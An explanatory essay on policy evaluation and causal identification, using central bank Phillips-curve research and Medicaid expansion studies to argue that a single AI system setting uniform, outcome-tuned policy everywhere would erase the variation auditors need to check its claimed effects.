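# How one AI system setting policy everywhere could remove the variation needed to evaluate it

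## What it takes to check a claim about a policy's effect

Policy evaluation is the branch of economics and statistics that tries to work out what a law, program or administrative rule has changed. When a city taxes sugary drinks and sales fall, an evaluator wants to know how much of the fall the tax caused. To find out, the evaluator compares actual sales with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people under a different policy. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it, usually from people or places under some other policy, such as a neighboring city or applicants who just missed a program's cutoff. Evaluation therefore depends on variation, meaning differences in policy between people, places or times. Governments have mostly created that variation unintentionally, by disagreeing with one another and changing their minds.

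Suppose one AI system set policy everywhere. It would choose the tax rates, hospital budgets and bail decisions, and each year it would publish results, such as that the job program raised employment by four points or that the new sentencing rule prevented 9,000 burglaries. An auditor with every record could see what the system did and what followed, but checking those claims also requires knowing what would have happened without the policies. If every town had the job program, the auditor would have no town without it to examine, and the only available estimate of what would have happened there may come from the system itself.

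### Why anyone would expect central decisions

No AI system sets policy everywhere, but the possibility is worth considering because an old argument against central decision-making may be losing force. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could gather the knowledge that efficient decisions require, because people on the spot hold most of it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this obstacle by turning local know-how into transferable data and by letting a single decision-maker process far more of that data.

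Their model has a headquarters and local managers. λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates everyone's assets, and α is the share of that effort's worth that the manager could realize alone. With two managers, central ownership produces more whenever λ > 1 + 3α, provided the local knowledge can be moved to headquarters. If headquarters can handle only half of the assets, λ has to be about twice as large. AI lowers the required λ again. As an early case they cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s used software at headquarters to set when each store mixed dough and baked. They allow for exceptions, such as rare situations with little data and laws that require human judgment, and expect the purely technical ones to shrink. The model is about who should own assets in a firm, so applying it to governments is an analogy. It also doesn't address whether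 anyone outside headquarters could tell how well the central decisions had worked.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, draws the opposite lesson from this history. The Soviet Union tried to build its own Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow, and ran it from the ministries. In the American original, inventors moved between start-ups that tried many things at once. Frey argues that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting existing technologies, while decentralized systems are better at finding new ones. Soviet planners also lacked benchmarks for judging how well a factory was doing, a smaller version of the problem of checking a policy's effect. The Cosmos Institute, in *AI won't fix central planning*, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that some knowledge exists only once somebody tries something. Sony's surveys, for example, found no demand for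 a tape player that could not record, but the Walkman sold. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, makes much the same argument.

Frey's evidence is suggestive at best, because the Soviet Union differed from California in many ways besides the centralization of research. The dispute is also entirely about whether a center would choose well, and even if it did, nobody might be able to confirm it.

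### Two outcomes, of which one is visible

Statisticians define a policy's effect on a unit, such as a person, firm or town, as the difference between two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the unit gets the policy, Y(0) is the outcome if it does not, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets these out in a table with one row per unit and one column per potential outcome. Only one of the two outcomes in each row can ever be observed. Because individual effects therefore can't be observed, evaluators usually try to estimate the average effect, which is the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0).

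When a person takes an aspirin and their headache goes, the headache might have gone anyway. Observing the person before and after doesn't show both potential outcomes for the same unit, because the person before and the person after are two different units. Each has two potential outcomes, and we see only two of the four.

In a hypothetical example, a lottery in the first year gives 50 of 100 towns a program that helps people look for work. In the second year, all 100 towns have it.

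| | Towns with the program | Towns without | Average employment with the program | Average employment without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 50 | 64% | 60% | 4 points |
| Year 2 | 100 | 0 | 66% | no data | no estimate |

In year one, the 50 towns without the program are used to estimate how the other 50 would have done without it. In year two, all 100 towns have the program, so the average of Y(1), the outcome with the program, can be estimated more precisely from twice as many towns. But there are no towns left from which to estimate the average of Y(0), the outcome without it. The program's effect is the difference between the two averages, so it can't be estimated from year two's data alone.

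The condition that failed is overlap, also called positivity. Write x for what the evaluator knows about a town, such as its size and past unemployment. Overlap requires that

0 < P(treated | x) < 1,

so that every kind of town has some chance of getting the program and some chance of missing it. The University of Oxford's *Chapter 9 Causal assumptions* adds a stricter version in which the chance stays a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1, because near the extremes there are so few comparisons that the estimates become very noisy. In year two the probability is 1 for every town. The left half of the condition still holds, and *Doubly Robust Kernel Statistics for Testing Distributional Treatment Effects* (2022) spells out what that buys: one-sided overlap is enough to learn the outcomes under the treatment, while the average effect requires both sides.

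This is a failure of identification, meaning that the available data, with stated assumptions, cannot determine the effect at all. Measuring employment more precisely, or in a thousand towns that all have the program, would improve the estimate of 66 but would not fill in the blank.

One way to estimate what would have happened without the policy, when there is no comparison group, is to forecast it. *Forecasted Treatment Effects* (Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner, 2023) extends each unit's pre-policy outcomes forward and averages the gaps between the forecasts and the actual outcomes. The individual forecasts can be poor as long as their errors average out to zero. Suppose employment without the program had been rising by a point a year and stood at 60 in year one. The forecast for year two is 61, so if employment is actually 66, the estimated effect is 5 points. But if an export boom added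 three points in every town in year two, employment without the program would have been 64. The true effect would then be 2 points, and nothing in the 100 towns' records would reveal the error.

Botosaru and colleagues assume there are no unforecastable common shocks of this kind. Correcting for one requires a group that experienced the shock but not the policy, or an outcome that the shock affected and the policy did not. They reproduce the findings of some earlier studies without using a control group, and they propose a useful check, which is to pretend that the policy began earlier than it did and see whether the method finds an effect where there was none. But this check covers only the years before the policy, so it can't detect a shock that comes afterwards. An outside auditor with the old records could run the same forecast as the AI system, which is a real safeguard in the first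 year or two. After twenty years of universal treatment, though, the forecast would rest on data from before the policy that was at least two decades old.

### Four ways to find a comparison

Randomization creates variation on purpose. In a simulation in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, 500 patients face a drug that does harm on balance, with a true average effect close to −0.5. A doctor who knows nothing about the patients flips a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the difference between the treated and untreated groups comes out at −0.55. The coin flip is unrelated to how a patient would fare, so the groups are alike on average. Randomization also lets the evaluator judge whether chance could explain a result. With the 100 towns, the evaluator can redraw the lottery thousands of times on a computer and count how often a gap of four points would appear if the program had no effect.

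Most policies are never assigned by lottery, so evaluators look for natural experiments. These are policy differences that arose for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and evaluators can use them almost like a randomized trial. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), written for the economics prize to David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, lists regional policy changes, admission cutoffs, and income thresholds in tax and benefit systems as common sources. Much of what economists know about minimum wages comes from differences between US states.

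Difference-in-differences uses variation in where and when a policy takes effect. If employment rises from 60 to 66 percent in towns that adopt a program and from 55 to 58 percent in towns that do not, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 points. The two groups may start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the program, employment would have changed by the same amount in both. Card used this reasoning to study what happened when Fidel Castro unexpectedly let Cubans emigrate in 1980 and Miami's labor force grew by around seven percent. Compared with four other cities, Miami's wages did not fall and its unemployment did not rise. The method cannot estimate a policy's effect in periods when everyone has the policy. As *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains, researchers then have to restrict themselves to the periods when some group did not yet have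 it.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff that decides who gets the treatment. One study in the textbook concerns HIV patients whose doctors started antiretroviral drugs once a count of certain white blood cells fell below 200. A patient at 199 and a patient at 201 are nearly the same, but only the first gets the drugs right away. There is no overlap, since the chance of treatment is 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it. The method instead assumes that patients' prospects would otherwise change smoothly around 200, so any jump there is due to the drugs. The variation comes from the arbitrary cutoff. The estimate holds at that cutoff and is of little use for a patient whose count is 500. It can also be wrong if something else changes at the same cutoff, or if people can manipulate their own score to cross it.

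An instrument is something that shifts who gets treated and affects the outcome in no other way. Angrist and Alan Krueger used birthdays. American children born in the same calendar year start school on the same date but may leave on turning 16 or 17, so those born early in the year can leave with less schooling. To use made-up figures, if a late birthday adds a tenth of a year of school and 0.9 percent to later earnings, a full year of school adds 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 percent. Their actual estimate was also 9 percent, compared with a raw association of 7 percent. It applies only to people whose schooling was changed by their birthday, which excludes anyone already bound for university. The variation comes from accidents of birth date, which affect schooling only because a rule sets the age at which children may leave.

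### Spillovers, and the price of trying things

One unit's policy often affects the outcomes of other units, which is called a spillover. For example, my friends' flu shots lower my chance of flu. Everything above has assumed that there are no spillovers. *Doubly Robust Estimation in Observational Studies with Partial Interference* (2018) measures a spillover by how an untreated person's outcome changes when the policy for the people around them changes.

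Spillovers could have biased even the year-one lottery. Suppose the program created no jobs and only helped people take them from neighboring towns, so that employment rose from 62 to 64 percent in towns with the program and fell from 62 to 60 percent in towns without it. The lottery would still show a four-point gap, but extending the program to all 100 towns would not raise employment. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) describes a related problem. A subsidy draws more applicants to a university with a fixed number of places, which raises the admission cutoff for everyone. Comparing subsidized with unsubsidized applicants misses this loss because both groups bear it. The usual remedy is to vary the policy one level up, for instance by subsidizing a different share of applicants in each region, but central control threatens that variation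 too.

Arkhangelsky and Rutgers also show that data from a single policy environment can identify the total effect of a small reform, provided the evaluator knows the exact rule by which a market allocates places. They add to each participant's outcome the effect of that participant's presence on everybody else, and call the sum Ψ. The effect of the reform is then the average of Ψ × s, where s is positive for the kinds of participants the reform makes more common and negative for those it makes rarer. To compute Ψ, they use people at the margin of admission, much as a regression discontinuity does. So even if an AI system set one rule for a whole country, that need not stop an auditor from learning whether a slightly larger subsidy would help. But the method relies on differences in treatment among people inside the market, covers only the spillovers that pass through the allocation itself,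 and works only for small changes. A large reform would put people in places that nobody like them had ever held, so there would be no data on how such people fare there.

Variation also means that some places get a policy that looks worse. Say program A raised employment in six of the ten towns that tried it, and program B in one of three. Giving every town program A next year is exploitation, choosing the option that now looks best. Giving some of them B is exploration, accepting a probable loss in order to learn. Three towns are very few, and B may be the better program. A hundred separate governments will explore without anyone planning it, because some mayors are stubborn or badly informed, while a single learner that always follows its best estimate may never go back to B. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar concern that, if AI steers choices nationwide, a whole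 country's learning would pass through one fixed template, which adapts poorly to local conditions.

### Four properties that come apart

"One AI system sets policy everywhere" runs together four properties, and each does something different to the evidence.

Having a single decision-maker does little by itself to make a policy harder to test. A ministry can hold a lottery to decide which of 100 towns get the policy more easily than 100 mayors can agree to hold one. But centralizing the decision removes the variation that came from mayors disagreeing, and the ministry then decides whether anything replaces it.

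The last columns of the table are empty in year two because policy was uniform, meaning everyone received the same treatment. Policy can also become uniform without a central authority, as it does when fifty legislatures copy one another's law.

A deterministic rule may treat different cases very differently, but it always gives cases with the same characteristics x the same treatment. The probability of receiving a given treatment is therefore 0 or 1 for any x, which violates overlap, the requirement that this probability lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the rule contains a cutoff known to outsiders, regression discontinuity can still recover the effect near that cutoff.

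A rule can also be tuned to the outcome, choosing the treatment by predicting who will benefit. In the simulation with 500 patients, a second, perfect doctor knows the drug's effect on each patient and prescribes it only where it does no harm. Treated patients end up 2.17 better off than untreated ones, though the drug's average effect across all patients is about −0.5. The treated patients do gain from the drug, by roughly 0.6 on average in this model, but the rest of the difference arises because the patients the doctor picked would have done better anyway. No human doctor has such knowledge, but an AI system that predicted outcomes very well would come closer to it than any official. A naive reading of its records could therefore overstate the benefits of its policies more than a similar reading of an official's records would.

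Existing institutions combine these four properties in different ways. A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole country and adjusts it in response to the outcome, while a national tax agency can be just as centralized and still choose some returns to audit at random. Comparing such cases can show which of the properties make a policy's effect harder to check.

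## Central banks: how successful control hides its own effects

A central bank changes its interest rate when inflation or employment drifts away from where the bank wants it. A thermostat works in much the same way, a comparison economists credit to Milton Friedman. Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at exactly 20 degrees all winter by running the furnace more on colder days. Someone with records of only the fuel use and the indoor temperature would find no correlation between them, and might conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house. To see the furnace's effect, they would have to switch it off for a night or wait for the thermostat to break.

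McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, trace the argument back at least to 1963, when John Kareken and Robert Solow used it to challenge Friedman's evidence on how money affects income. They pointed out that if monetary policy kept income perfectly stable, the data would show no relationship between money and income, even if one existed. In a 1972 passage that Vansteenberghe (2026) quotes at length in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Stephen Goldfeld and Alan Blinder added that an authority's policies will seem weak if it stabilizes the economy well and powerful if it is incompetent. Evaluating governments by such correlations would therefore tend to give the good ones poor ratings.

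### How the slope comes out backwards

The best-studied example is the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and the strength of the economy. In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that British wages between 1861 and 1913 had risen faster when unemployment was low. Central banks use modern versions of the curve to judge how much output they must give up to bring inflation down. By the 2010s, inflation in the United States hardly seemed to move with unemployment, and some economists concluded that the curve had weakened or disappeared. McLeay and Tenreyro showed that an intact Phillips curve and a competent central bank would together produce this kind of data. Phillips's data did not have this problem, because Britain was on the gold standard in that period and nobody was managing inflation as central banks do now.

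Their argument works even in a model that leaves out time and expectations. Let π be inflation minus the bank's target, and let x be the output gap, meaning how far output stands above the level the economy can sustain. Then

π = κx + u,

where κ is the slope of the Phillips curve and is positive, so a boom raises inflation. The term u is a cost-push shock, such as a jump in oil prices, which raises inflation at any given level of output. The bank dislikes both missing its inflation target and having output away from its sustainable level. It therefore chooses x to minimize

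π² + λx²,

where λ is the weight it puts on output. (A real bank chooses an interest rate, which then moves x.) Replacing π with κx + u and setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives 2κ(κx + u) + 2λx = 0. The bracket is just π, so κπ + λx = 0, which means that

π = −(λ/κ)x.

Take κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25. The bank's best choice is then x = −u, which leaves inflation at half of u.

| Cost-push shock (u) | Output gap the bank chooses (x) | Inflation relative to target (π) |
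|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | +2 | −1 |

The true curve holds in every row. In the first, 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1. One more point of output would always have added half a point of inflation. But a regression of inflation on the output gap across these rows gives a slope of −0.5, and a researcher who read that slope as the effect of output on inflation would conclude that booms lower inflation.

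When consumer spending surges, the bank raises interest rates and cancels the boom, so the data never include the swings in demand that would have moved the economy along the Phillips curve. When oil prices jump, the bank accepts some extra inflation and some lost output, so high inflation and low output appear together, and the regression measures how the bank trades off inflation against output.

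More data doesn't help, because every additional year lies on the same line. McLeay and Tenreyro simulated 1,000 periods of a fuller model with a true slope of 0.1275 and estimated a slope of −1/6. A million periods would only make the estimate of −1/6 more precise. This is a failure of identification, like the missing column of towns without a job program in the first section. The line π = −0.5x fits an economy with κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 and one with κ = 1 and λ = 0.5 equally well.

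Publishing λ would not solve this, because an auditor could use it to recover only the value of κ that the bank had been using. If λ was 0.25, the auditor could divide it by the 0.5 in the data and get κ = 0.5. But suppose the bank wrongly believed that κ was 0.25, and adjusted output until inflation and the gap were in what it took to be the right proportion. The data would then lie on π = −x, whatever the true value of κ. The auditor would divide 0.25 by 1, get 0.25, and wrongly confirm the bank's estimate.

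### What the bank's errors reveal

No real bank controls output perfectly. It has to estimate the output gap, its forecasts miss, and its interest rate works with a lag. These errors leave some variation in demand, from which the true slope can show through. Vansteenberghe gives a formula for how much. Let the output gap be x = d − aπ, where d is whatever movement in demand the bank fails to cancel and a is how strongly it cuts output when inflation rises. If d and u are independent, with variances σ_d² and σ_u², the regression slope is

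(κσ_d² − aσ_u²) / (σ_d² + a²σ_u²).

In the example, a is κ/λ = 2. With no uncancelled demand, the formula gives a slope of −0.5, as before. If the demand the bank fails to cancel has the same variance as the cost-push shocks, the slope is −0.3. At four times the variance it is zero, which is the flat curve that worried economists. The estimate comes close to the true slope only when the variance of uncancelled demand is much larger than that of the cost-push shocks. At 100 times the variance, it is 0.46.

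McLeay and Tenreyro found the same pattern in a much larger model that the Bank of England built for forecasting. When they simulated it with a rule estimated from how the Bank had set interest rates, inflation rose with the output gap. When they replaced that rule with the optimal one and left the rest of the model unchanged, inflation fell as the output gap rose.

This is closely related to the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy will generally change when the policy does, because people base their expectations on it. Something similar happens in the example above, even without expectations. If the bank raises λ from 0.25 to 1, the measured slope goes from −0.5 to −2, although the economy itself has not changed. Anyone who used the old slope to predict the results of the new policy would be badly wrong.

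Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Economists have mostly used both ideas to explain why policies fail. McLeay and Tenreyro point out that a regularity can also vanish because a policy works, even though the causal relationship behind it remains. They also note that the same statistics can mislead the central bank itself. If it takes a flat estimate at face value, it may overestimate how much lowering inflation reduces output, and hesitate when it should act.

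### The American record

McLeay and Tenreyro measured the slope of the Phillips curve under successive chairs of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They shifted each chair's term six quarters later because interest rates take time to affect the economy. They also used unemployment instead of output. Unemployment is high when output is low, so a working Phillips curve slopes downward in their data.

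| Chair | Period | Slope of inflation against unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Martin | 1957–1971 | −0.94 |
| Burns and Miller | 1971–1980 | +0.21 |
| Volcker, early years | 1981–1983 | −2.27 |
| Volcker, later years | 1984–1988 | +0.01 |
| Greenspan | 1989–2007 | +0.15 |
| Bernanke and Yellen | 2007–2018 | −0.13 |

The Phillips curve is easiest to see in periods when policy was moving the economy. In William Martin's later years, loose policy let unemployment fall too low and inflation rose. Paul Volcker then raised interest rates sharply to end high inflation, and unemployment soared. Under Alan Greenspan, whose term covered most of a long calm period, the slope nearly disappeared. That fits the thermostat story, but a flat slope doesn't always mean good management. The curve also vanished under Arthur Burns in the 1970s, when oil shocks pushed up inflation and unemployment together and the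 Federal Reserve failed to contain them.

For 1990 to 2018, the steepest national estimate is −0.20. Controlling for the inflation that forecasters expected brings it to −0.17, and adding past inflation brings it to between −0.01 and −0.08. A flatter curve could also explain estimates like these. Vansteenberghe describes two recent attempts to settle the question with models of the whole economy. Del Negro and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the curve really had become much flatter, while Bergholt and colleagues attributed more of the change to monetary policy. Each team had to make assumptions about how the bank behaves or how shocks spread, and those assumptions led them to different conclusions about the same history.

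### Cities that share an interest rate

The Federal Reserve reacts to national conditions and can't set different interest rates for Dallas and Chicago. It therefore doesn't correct a local boom that barely changes the national average, and researchers can see what the boom does to local prices. Terry Fitzgerald and Juan Pablo Nicolini saw in 2014 that this offers a way around the problem, and they applied it to data from US cities. Nakamura (2022) gives the example of a recession that hits Texas but not Illinois. Researchers can then use a difference-in-differences comparison to measure how much inflation falls in Texas relative to Illinois.

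Suppose Texas and Illinois each made up half the country, with κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 as before. Demand is 2 points high in Texas and 2 points low in Illinois, and an oil shock of u = 2 hits both. The demand differences cancel out in the national average, so the bank responds only to the oil shock and lowers output by 2 points everywhere. Texas then has a gap of 0 and inflation of 2, and Illinois has a gap of −4 and inflation of 0. The national averages, a gap of −2 and inflation of 1, lie on the bank's line with its misleading slope of −0.5. But between the states, inflation differs by 2 points and the gap by 4, which gives the true slope of 0.5.

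McLeay and Tenreyro tried this on 28 metropolitan areas that contain over a third of the US population. They used 1,525 half-yearly observations from 1990 to 2017 to relate each area's inflation, excluding food and energy, to its unemployment rate. Their estimates all control for expected inflation, the area's previous inflation and the season, but differ in which comparisons they use.

| Comparison | Slope |
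|---|---|
| All areas and years together | −0.150 |
| After removing permanent differences between areas | −0.162 |
| After removing whatever all areas shared in a given year | −0.272 |
| After removing both | −0.379 |

The curve steepens mainly because the later estimates remove what the areas shared in each year, including national monetary policy and nationwide cost shocks. That would be expected if the bank's reactions had been hiding the curve. The last estimate is two and a half times the first, with a standard error of 0.052, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to check the assumption that the slope is the same in every city, or to rule out a cost shock confined to one city, which could still distort the result. The survey of expected inflation covers only four broad regions, so it can't capture differences between cities within them.

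Hazell, Herreno and colleagues (2022), in *The slope of the Phillips Curve*, applied the idea to US states, using price indexes they built going back to 1978. They focused on goods and services that people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, since a company that sets one price nationwide won't lower it for a recession in Texas. They found that the slope was already small in the early 1980s and has declined only modestly since. This changes the reading of the Volcker years, when people came to believe that the Federal Reserve would keep inflation low. That belief reduced inflation just as unemployment was rising, so the national data made the curve look far too steep. In their 2021 draft, Hazell and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall in core inflation between 1981 and 1986 to lower long-run expectations. When they did not remove the changes that all states shared in each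 period, their estimated slope for the years before 1990 was 50 to 100 times steeper.

The draft also shows why regional slopes tend to look steeper than national ones. Firms consider future conditions when they set prices, so they react more to unemployment that they expect to last. A typical regional regression measures ψ = κ/(1 − βρ), where ρ is how much of today's unemployment persists into the next period and β, slightly below 1, is the weight on the future. If ρ is 0.9 and β is 0.99, ψ is about nine times κ. Comparing McLeay and Tenreyro's −0.379 with the national estimates of −0.20 or flatter is therefore unreliable. Comparisons among their four city estimates are less affected, since all four use the same cities and nearly the same equation.

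### If the optimizer reached the cities too

In the example of the 100 towns, giving every town the same program made comparison impossible, but here the uniform interest rate makes it possible. The bank does not offset local shocks, and those shocks provide the useful differences.

If the authority could also set a local tax or subsidy in each state, and used it to minimize π² + λx² state by state, it would cancel the boom in Texas and the slump in Illinois. After the oil shock of 2, both states would have a gap of −2 and inflation of 1, so there would be no difference between them to compare. If Texas then suffered an extra cost shock of 1, the authority would move its gap to −3, and its inflation would be 1.5. Compared with Illinois, Texas would have half a point more inflation and one point less output, a slope of −0.5. The regional data would contain the same error as the national data,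 so a researcher who checked one against the other would be wrongly reassured.

An authority with such tools would have a reason to use them. McLeay and Tenreyro note that in their model with several regions, the best policy for welfare would take into account the differences between regions as well as the national average. Central banks ignore those differences mostly because a single interest rate cannot reduce them. An AI system that set local taxes and spending as well as the interest rate could reduce them, but the better it corrected local shocks, the less anyone could learn from those shocks.

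Even today's regional evidence shows only how local inflation responds to local slack. Comparing cities can't tell us how much a rate increase reduces national output, because the interest rate is the same everywhere and its effect drops out of the comparison. Relative effects between regions also do not by themselves give the national effect.

### Other ways out, and why they narrow

Researchers can instead control for the cost-push shocks directly. Robert Gordon's "triangle" model of inflation includes food and energy prices, import prices, productivity and the price controls of the early 1970s. This works best when the shocks are large and obvious, as they were in that decade. But a researcher has to find every shock that forces the bank to trade inflation against output, and the important ones change. Some economists think that financial trouble after 2008 raised prices while it depressed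 output, an effect that oil prices would not capture. Gordon's estimated slope shrank from −0.50 to −0.31 when he extended the end of his sample from 1996 to 2013. Under perfect control, even a complete list of shocks might not be enough. In the first example x always equals −u, so a regression that holds the shock constant leaves no variation in output from which to estimate the slope.

The other alternative is an instrument for output that is unrelated to cost-push shocks, such as interest rate changes that the bank made for no economic reason. Christina and David Romer constructed a series of these by taking the Federal Reserve's intended rate changes and removing the part that its own forecasts could explain. Vansteenberghe reports that Barnichon and Mesters used this series for 1969 to 2007 and estimated a slope of −0.42 against unemployment, steeper than conventional methods had found.

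These leftovers have been shrinking. McLeay and Tenreyro calculate that their standard deviation since 1990 is 2.5 times smaller than before, because the Federal Reserve now sets rates more systematically. An instrument that barely varies produces estimates too imprecise to be of much use, and a perfectly systematic bank would leave no instrument at all. Some researchers instead use the jump in financial markets in the half hour around an announcement. That jump isolates a policy shock only if investors are reacting to the decision alone, but they may also be learning what the bank knows about the economy. Using changes in government spending doesn't solve the problem either, because a bank that offsets swings in demand will also offset the effect of spending on demand.

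Optimal policy does create usable variation in one case. A central bank that can make binding promises does better by keeping output down for a while after a cost shock has passed, because the promise lowers expected inflation when the shock hits. The later output gaps then come from old shocks, so in McLeay and Tenreyro's simple model researchers can use past gaps as an instrument and recover the true slope. If cost shocks persist for long, though, past gaps are correlated with today's shock and the method fails.

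### What seventy years of work have settled

Vansteenberghe's October 2026 survey concludes that economists have established the direction of the Phillips curve and its rough size since central banks adopted inflation targets. In every design that doesn't rule it out by assumption, more slack means lower inflation, and the effect is small. But the credible designs measure different things. Regional data give a slope for local goods, and interest-rate shocks give a national one if they really are shocks. A study of Belgian firms found that prices follow costs closely but costs barely rise with output. None of these designs provides a national slope that would stay the same when policy changed, which a bank would need to evaluate a new policy. Vansteenberghe recommends reporting ranges and directions instead of single numbers, and choosing policies that work across the range.

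The bank's own role is even harder to test. A common explanation for stable inflation is that everyone knows the bank would raise rates by more than any rise in inflation. John Cochrane argued in 2011 that in the standard model the bank never has to carry out this threat, so the record can't show whether it would have. Others have replied that the bank's response can be estimated, but only by adding assumptions about the bank or the economy. Data from calm years can't test a bank's claim that its resolve prevented a crisis.

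Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, extends the problem to the bank's intentions. Suppose inflation is 4 percent and the target is 2 percent. One bank normally raises its rate by 2 points for each point of excess inflation, but overlooks half of this excess because it comes from oil. Another bank overlooks none of the excess, but always raises its rate by only 1 point for each point. Both raise rates by 2 points, so the public can't tell from their actions which bank is making a sensible exception and which is soft on inflation.

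A central bank could make itself easier to check by adding small random changes to its interest rate, which would help researchers estimate the effects of its policy. Economists have studied the related question of whether a bank should experiment to learn how the economy works. Volker Wieland found in 2000 that an ideal learner would sometimes tighten policy more than seemed necessary, because too much caution could leave it with a lasting misjudgment. Later work that Vansteenberghe reviews mostly found small gains from deliberate experiments. Those calculations count only how much better the bank would steer the economy, not the value of letting others check its work.

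## Medicaid and minimum wages: what differences between places reveal

A central bank sets one interest rate for a whole country, but US states set many of their own policies, and economists have learned a lot by comparing them. One of the most useful comparisons is between states that expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act and states that did not. It is possible only because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that states could decline the expansion, which Congress had meant to apply everywhere.

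Medicaid is the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. Until 2014 it covered few adults apart from pregnant women, people with disabilities and very poor parents. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 opened it to adults in families with incomes below 138 percent of the federal poverty line, and required every state to take part. In May 2012, *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) still described the expansion as coming to all states. That June, the Supreme Court ruled in NFIB v. Sebelius that states could decline to expand without losing the Medicaid money they already received. The ruling let researchers compare states that expanded with states that did not. By the end of 2014, 26 states and the District of Columbia had expanded, and others followed in later years.

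### Counting deaths that did not happen

In *Medicaid and Mortality*, Miller, Johnson and Wherry (2019) used the split to estimate how many deaths the expansion prevented. They selected citizens who had answered a large Census Bureau survey between 2008 and 2013, would be 55 to 64 in 2014, and had either a low income or no high school degree. They left out residents of four states and the District of Columbia, which had covered poor adults before 2014, and people whose disability benefits already qualified them for Medicaid. They then matched the remaining 566,000 people to federal records of Medicaid enrollment and of deaths through 2017.

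In simplified form, their model is

Y(s,t) = a(s) + b(t) + τ × D(s,t),

where Y(s,t) is the death rate in state s in year t. The term a(s) captures lasting differences between states, and b(t) captures whatever changed in all states in a given year. D is 1 if the state has expanded Medicaid and 0 if it has not, so τ is the effect of expanding.

Everyone in the sample was getting older, so death rates rose everywhere, but they rose faster in the states that did not expand Medicaid. In the expansion states, the annual rate went from about 1.3 percent just before expansion to an average of 1.49 percent afterwards. If those states had followed the same path as the others, their rate would have averaged 1.63 percent. The estimated effect of expansion is a reduction of 0.13 percentage points, or about 8 percent. Without the other states for comparison, someone might have concluded that Medicaid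 increased deaths. About 3.7 million people in the expansion states met the sample's criteria, so the estimate implies roughly 4,800 fewer deaths a year, or 19,200 over four years. Miller and colleagues also estimated that expansion in the other states would have prevented 15,600 deaths, assuming the effect would have been the same there.

Their checks are fairly convincing. Death rates in the two groups of states had moved together before 2014. Afterwards, they found no difference between the groups among people who were already 65 and had Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans. In a smaller sample with recorded causes of death, deaths from disease fell but deaths from accidents and other outside causes did not. Still, a test for different trends before 2014 can miss a small difference. They calculate that the largest one their test would probably have missed could account for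 0.09 points of the 0.21-point reduction they found in the fourth year.

Wyse and Meyer (2025), in *Saved by Medicaid*, applied the same idea to nearly everyone the expansion was meant for. They linked the 2010 census to tax records and identified 37 million low-income adults who were aged 19 to 59 that year. Expansion raised the share enrolled in Medicaid by 12 percentage points and reduced deaths in the whole group by 2.5 percent. If expansion affected only those who enrolled because of it, their risk of dying fell by 0.025 ÷ 0.12, or about 21 percent. NBER's summary of the study, *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025), estimates that expansion saved about 27,400 lives and that the remaining states could have prevented another 12,800 deaths by expanding in 2014.

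The total is much less certain than it looks. Reason's *Debunking the 100000 Medicaid Deaths Myth* (2025) gives the range of the estimated reduction as 0.40 to 4.52 percent. Scaling the 27,400 in proportion gives about 4,400 to 49,500 lives. The two studies also disagree about the size of the effect. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that being enrolled in a given year cut a person's risk of death by 35 to 63 percent, depending on how ill the new enrollees would otherwise have been. The results for a similar age group in Wyse and Meyer's 2023 draft of *Saved by Medicaid* ruled out an effect as large as Miller and colleagues' main estimate.

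Wyse and Meyer published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose whichever method gives the most striking result. Reviewers at the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy later objected that Wyse and Meyer had departed from the plan. According to an article in City Journal, they should have discussed the changes in the paper but had reasonable grounds for making them.

### What Oregon's lottery could detect

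Oregon had already run an experiment closer to the ideal. In 2008 the state had enough money to add about 10,000 adults to a Medicaid program that it had closed to newcomers. It opened a list, which 89,824 people joined, and drew 35,169 of them by lottery. Only about 30 percent of the winners enrolled, because many never returned the forms and others earned too much to qualify.

Finkelstein and colleagues therefore used the lottery as an instrument. Winning raised the chance of having insurance by about 25 percentage points, so they could divide any difference between winners and losers by roughly 0.25 to get the effect of insurance itself. In the first year, insurance increased hospital admissions by 30 percent and outpatient visits by more than half. It also made people a quarter less likely to have an unpaid medical bill with a collection agency. People with insurance reported better health,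 although much of that improvement appeared before they began seeing doctors more often.

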